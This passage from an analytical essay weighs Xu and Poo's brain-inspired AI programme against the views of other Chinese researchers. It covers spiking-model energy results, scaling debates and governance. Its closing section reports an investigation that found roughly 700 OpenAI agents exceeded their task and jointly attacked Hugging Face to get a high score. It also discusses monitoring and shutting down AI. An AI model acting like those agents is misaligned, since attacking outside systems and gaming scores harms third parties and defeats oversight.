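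The model again lost some ability in the conversion. It averaged 66.3 on eight general tests, compared with 69.6 for Qwen3-4B, and the gap was wider on hard problems. On a 2025 mathematics competition, its best version scored 43%, while Qwen's reasoning version scored 73%.

This time the team also designed a circuit for the pulses and simulated it in detail. At 500 megahertz it drew 317 milliwatts, 46.5% less than the 593 milliwatts of an ordinary 8-bit design. That figure is far more believable than the 85% calculated in 2025, though it still does not come from a finished chip. It also measures power, not energy per answer. The circuit feeds in each number over seven steps, so if it takes longer to finish the same job, it will save less than 46.5% of the energy.

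The code for both generations is public, and a journal version of the 2025 paper appeared in 2026. No independent group is known to have reproduced the results.

### Whether engineers need the brain

The main objection to Xu and Poo is that ordinary models have come to use much less energy without much help from neuroscience. Elsworth and colleagues reported that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and the company attributed much of the drop to more efficient software. According to Chen and colleagues, early designs that closely imitated nerve cells performed poorly, and the field advanced when researchers turned to backpropagation and other mathematical methods. Some of the resulting networks still resembled the brain. The language models that best predicted the next word were also the best at predicting brain activity in people who were listening or reading.

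SpikingBrain partly supports the objection. Pan and colleagues compare its compressed summary to human memory, but the technique comes from earlier work on making transformers more efficient, and Alibaba and Moonshot have adopted similar mixtures of attention. *探索神经启发与计算智能融合的技术路径*, a 2026 summary of a Chinese forum on AI and neuroscience, reports that specialists agreed brain mechanisms have been hard to turn into working algorithms, though they still recommended varied structures and local learning.

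A defender of Xu and Poo could answer that engineers have been moving towards the brain's main way of saving energy, which is to leave most of the network idle. Many large models now activate only some of their modules for each token. Neuromorphic chips would extend this to single units, which GPUs cannot do efficiently, adding to the savings already made in software.

The case is best for machines that carry their own power supply. At the 2026 World Robot Conference, Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich asked whether the world could power one to ten billion humanoid robots that use today's computing methods, as Wei (2026) reported in *WRC2026*. Wei found brain-inspired computing entering robots through perception and low-level control, where a sensor's readings may stay the same for much of the time. A robot that has to balance all day on one battery would benefit from halving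 the power those circuits use, even if data centres never adopt spiking language models.

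## Where other Chinese researchers disagree with him

Several of China's best-known AI researchers share Xu's complaint that large models learn from what people have already recorded and not from acting in the world. They disagree with him about whether to build on these models anyway, and about what engineers should take from the brain.

### Four other positions

Zhu Songchun (朱松纯), the director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, argues that enlarging present models cannot produce general AI. In a talk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, he called faith in the scaling law a superstition, according to Guangming Online's *通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”* (2026). The scaling law is the rule of thumb that a network improves with its size, training data and computing power. Zhu said that a large model matches patterns, has no motive of its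 own and can never answer why it should do something. In the edited text of the speech, *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026), he says the essence of intelligence lies in an agent's own values, which lead it to explore and create. His method is "small data, big tasks", whereas a language model uses enormous data for the small task of guessing the next word. His example is Tong Tong, a simulated child. He told the broadcaster CGTN, in remarks that appear in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, that Tong Tong started in a small room with toys on a table and moved to an apartment with a simulated family. It now has a whole town, where one task was to find out who was responsible for a stray cat.

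Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), founder and current chair of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, sees three routes to general AI and expects it to need a combination of them. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the routes he named in June 2023: using big data and computing power, training embodied models by trial and error, and emulating the brain. In June 2026 he talked mostly about robots in an interview with several media outlets, which 智东西 published as *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026). Many robot makers join separate models for vision, language and action, which Huang finds sensible for a particular job such as moving parts. His academy instead wants a "world model", a single network that takes in what the robot senses, predicts what will happen next and chooses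 an action. He thinks robots could match people at everyday physical work in two or three years. He looks to live interaction for training data, through smart glasses, brain-computer interfaces and pairs of robots that play table tennis against each other.

Tang Jie (唐杰) of Tsinghua University is the closest of the four to Xu in his views. He founded the AI company Zhipu and has designed several large language models, so he has a stake in their success. Hannas and colleagues quote him as saying in 2024 that the scaling law "still has a long way to go", though he does not think it guarantees general AI. He argues that human-level AI must also be "embodied in the world". He thinks a machine need not work the way the brain does, but that studying how the brain works may suggest better designs.

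Zeng Yi (曾毅), who runs a laboratory for brain-inspired intelligence at Xu's own institute, takes a much stricter line than Xu on imitating the brain. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, he said that people could achieve AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only by mirroring the brain's structure, its mechanisms and the laws of natural evolution. His team is building a general platform out of spiking networks and said it was ready to spend 20 years or more on the work. One of its 2023 papers describes a spiking network with a theory of mind, the capacity to work out what others know or want, which helped simulated agents cooperate and compete.

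Zeng's statement and Tang's are both old by the standards of this field, and either man may have changed his mind since.

### Foundation or dead end

Zhu has compared the achievements of China's large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. On this view, rising test scores are not evidence of progress towards general AI. Xu and Poo drew the opposite conclusion in 2023, citing the models' growing ability as one reason to think the approach feasible.

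That growth has continued. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, its Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken more than four months.

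The results in mathematics are harder to explain away as better test-taking, because there were no known answers for the models to learn. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved a Millennium Prize problem in fluid dynamics, as Huxiu reported in *越懂AI越害怕* (2026). A month later OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 more problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zhu was wrong, at least about mathematics, when he listed a lack of mathematical reasoning among the reasons large models could not lead to general AI. So were Hannas and colleagues, who wrote as late as January 2025 that such models had no "core reasoning engine" and that nobody had a theoretical basis for expecting one to emerge.

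Zhu could reply that he was criticizing the enlargement of existing models, and that developers have done much more than that. They also train models to reason in steps, reward them for correct answers and let them use tools. The Epoch index cannot separate the effects of these methods from the effect of size. But Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model partly to more computing power, so scale still seems to help. This fits Tang's position well, and it also fits Xu's, since he never argued that size alone would be enough.

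Of Zhu's case, only his point about motives still holds. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), people chose the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model, mostly with a single prompt each. Huang also said in his interview that until AI has self-awareness, someone must still decide which problem is worth solving, so research cannot be entirely the machine's own. Whether this matters depends on the definition of general AI. If the term means matching people across most mental tasks, a machine that did so only on request would qualify. Zhu also requires general AI to set its own goals, and by that standard no result on an assigned problem could count in favour of large models.

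Tong Tong is weak evidence for the alternative. Guangming Online reported that Tong Tong's third version came first overall in an "authoritative" evaluation and beat models such as GPT-5 on six tasks, but did not name the evaluation. GPT-5 was almost a year old by then. Zhu's institute has also designed its own test for general AI, the Tong Test, which Yuan (2025) describes in *Song-Chun Zhu* as measuring values as well as abilities. A system built to Zhu's definition would be expected to do well on a test based on the same definition.

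Large models are still not general in the ordinary sense. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model still failed most of the projects, but a sixteenfold improvement in about a year suggests that large models are more likely an incomplete basis for general AI than a dead end.

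### The Georgetown report's reading of Xu

Hannas and colleagues include Xu and Poo in their survey of leading Chinese scientists, in which they find "a high degree of skepticism" that language models can lead to general AI by themselves. Some of the others are plainly sceptical. Li Wu, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, said in 2024 that people who cared only about adding parameters would not achieve true intelligence.

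The entry on Xu and Poo cites only their essay. Hannas and colleagues fairly paraphrase the two scientists as believing that embodiment will help language models grow towards general AI. The entry then contrasts the models with the brain's varied cells and selective wiring, and quotes the sentence in which Xu and Poo suggest improving or replacing backpropagation.

This reading holds if the emphasis is on "by themselves". Xu and Poo expected models that work with robots to have "more general and powerful capabilities", which implies that models trained on language alone lack something.

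The essay does not show that Xu doubted large models as a foundation. Hannas and colleagues leave out that it calls them a feasible approach and says their capability was growing "without an upper bound identified". Someone who thought the models were nearing a limit would be unlikely to write that.

The quotation about backpropagation is also out of context. The essay proposes new learning rules as part of the plan to save energy, but in a survey of doubts about language models, the proposal looks like a reason why the models cannot become general.

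Hannas and colleagues also disagree with Xu about multimodal models, a subject that matters more to him. They argue in a note that images, video and sound "do not fundamentally augment" a model's intelligence, and that their doubts about text models therefore apply to multimodal ones too. Xu has defended the opposite view since 2021. They include him in their survey of sceptics although they reject one of his main remedies.

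Their study of the research literature adds little about Xu. They collected 78 papers by Chinese researchers on general AI and language models, discarded 15 as off topic, and picked out 24 on the models' shortcomings. They name Xu as an author of one and Zhu as an author of six. Papers selected this way can illustrate what critics work on but not how common their doubts are.

### Whether general ability needs the brain

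Xu and Poo would see it as a great success if a spiking network did everything an ordinary model does with a tenth of the electricity. That might not satisfy Zeng, who wants to copy the brain to get a kind of intelligence that he thinks other designs cannot provide.

Nearly all of Xu's published reasons concern efficiency. In the essay, he and Poo also write that the brain performs "much more complex tasks" than language models do, and that new learning methods could make the models more flexible as well as more efficient. But they don't name any mental ability that an ordinary network can never acquire.

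The one paper by Xu that Hannas and colleagues selected comes closest to an argument about ability. He wrote it with Zhang Tielin and others, and he and Poo cite it in their essay. It is about catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. If someone trains a network to recognise birds and then only aircraft, the second round of training may overwrite the connections it used to recognise birds. People keep learning for decades without losing so much, so a solution based on the brain would add a real ability. However, the title also mentions "low computational cost", and the paper offers a brain-inspired way to reduce forgetting without ruling out others. The SpikingBrain models of 2025 and 2026 do not strengthen the case for ability either, since they gained speed but lost some accuracy in the conversion.

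Huang has made both arguments. His route of brain emulation treats the brain as a source of general intelligence in its own right, but in the 2026 interview he talked about the brain's efficiency. A camera that takes 30 one-megapixel pictures a second gives a robot's computer 30 million pixels to process every second, even if nothing has moved. Huang says a person in the dark can notice a single flash because it triggers one nerve cell and then a chain of others, while the rest of the visual system has little to do. He wants robots to be this selective. His academy is still interested in the brain as a source of general intelligence. Its June 2026 conference had a full-day forum on AI and neuroscience, with a separate discussion of brain-inspired routes to the next generation of AI, according to Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026).

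The academy's own best-known recent work supports the opposite view. In February 2026 *Nature* published the academy's paper on a multimodal model that predicts the next fragment of a sequence, as ordinary language models do, and treats text, images and video the same way. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* connected the paper with Huang's claim that the path to general AI had been found. If Huang is right, general AI can be reached without copying the brain.

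The mathematical results of 2026 are a bigger problem for Zeng than for Xu. They came from a company that builds ordinary large models, not copies of the brain, so they are evidence against the idea that advanced reasoning requires a brain-like design. But Zeng's condition was that AI be meaningful and beneficial, and a proof in fluid dynamics cannot show whether it is. Xu's argument still holds because he looks to the brain only for ways to make intelligence more efficient.

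### Danger and control

In the last paragraph of their essay, Xu and Poo give a severe warning about risk. They fear that the power to design and use language models will end up with a few large companies, which mainly seek profit, and with individuals "whose motives are uncertain". They write that the results could be "no less dangerous than the unregulated use of nuclear power or biotechnology". They call for global governance that takes a long-term view and has the agreement of all governments and industries. They admit that political, social and cultural differences will make this difficult but consider it necessary "for the survival of humanity".

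Xu and Poo warn about who controls AI, but they present governments only as part of the solution. A government can also misuse a powerful model, and omitting that risk is convenient for the head of a state laboratory. Xu and Poo also do not explain who would inspect developers, what an agreement would forbid or how anyone would enforce it. The cheaper computing in their technical programme would weaken the hold of a few rich companies, but it would also give more individuals with uncertain motives access to strong models.

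Zhu distrusts this kind of warning. In Shanghai he attacked talk of an AI threat as an error, calling it "Oppenheimer-style marketing", after the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. He meant that companies attract investors by presenting their product as dangerously powerful. Huxiu's writer partly agrees, arguing that each alarm draws more money and national rivalry into AI. But companies can profit from a warning that is also true. Xu and Poo make a nuclear comparison too, and they had nothing to sell by frightening people about large companies.

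Zhu takes safety seriously, but he expects it to come from the machine's own values. He argues that people trust each other when they recognise shared values, and that a large model has none to recognise. In a 2026 brochure, his institute promises general AI that is explainable and safe because values drive it, with Chinese ethical thought as the foundation. Hannas and colleagues think this would suit the Chinese leadership, since an AI with officially approved values would be less likely to undermine the state. That is their inference about motives, but it points to a problem with Zhu's plan. Somebody has to choose the values, and a machine that sets its own goals would be harder to correct if they were chosen badly.

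He is less hopeful about global agreement than Xu and Poo are. In his speech he recalled that in June 2026 the American government, citing national security, had required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models. He concluded that China must control its own hardware and software. Xu has also stressed Chinese components, but the essay's call for consensus among all governments is hard to reconcile with each government building its own AI for fear of being cut off.

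Huang addresses the practical problem of control most directly. He told 智东西 that robots' behaviour must stay within rules. Engineers can monitor what a robot senses, what it intends and how its internal state changes, so they can step in before it acts. He did not expect machines to develop a deep-seated wish to attack.

A case from the following month suggests that AI can do harm without such a wish. According to Huxiu, an independent investigation found that about 700 OpenAI agents had gone beyond their assigned task during a July test and jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in order to get a high score. Huang was talking about robots, and his monitoring might have stopped the attack, but only if the people or programs on watch had recognised it in time and been able to halt hundreds of agents at once.

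Xu and Poo discuss companies and individuals who might misuse a capable system, but not what to do if the system itself pursues a goal in a way nobody wanted. They propose no method for testing its aims, restricting its access or shutting it down. It is unclear whether Xu has discussed how to control such a system in a talk, because few of his talks survive in any detail.

The omission matters because the academy planned in 2023 to build on Zidong Taichu towards "self-evolving general AI". Three years later, 智东西 summed up Huang's view of self-evolving AI as "feasible but not controllable", though he did not want people to exaggerate the danger.
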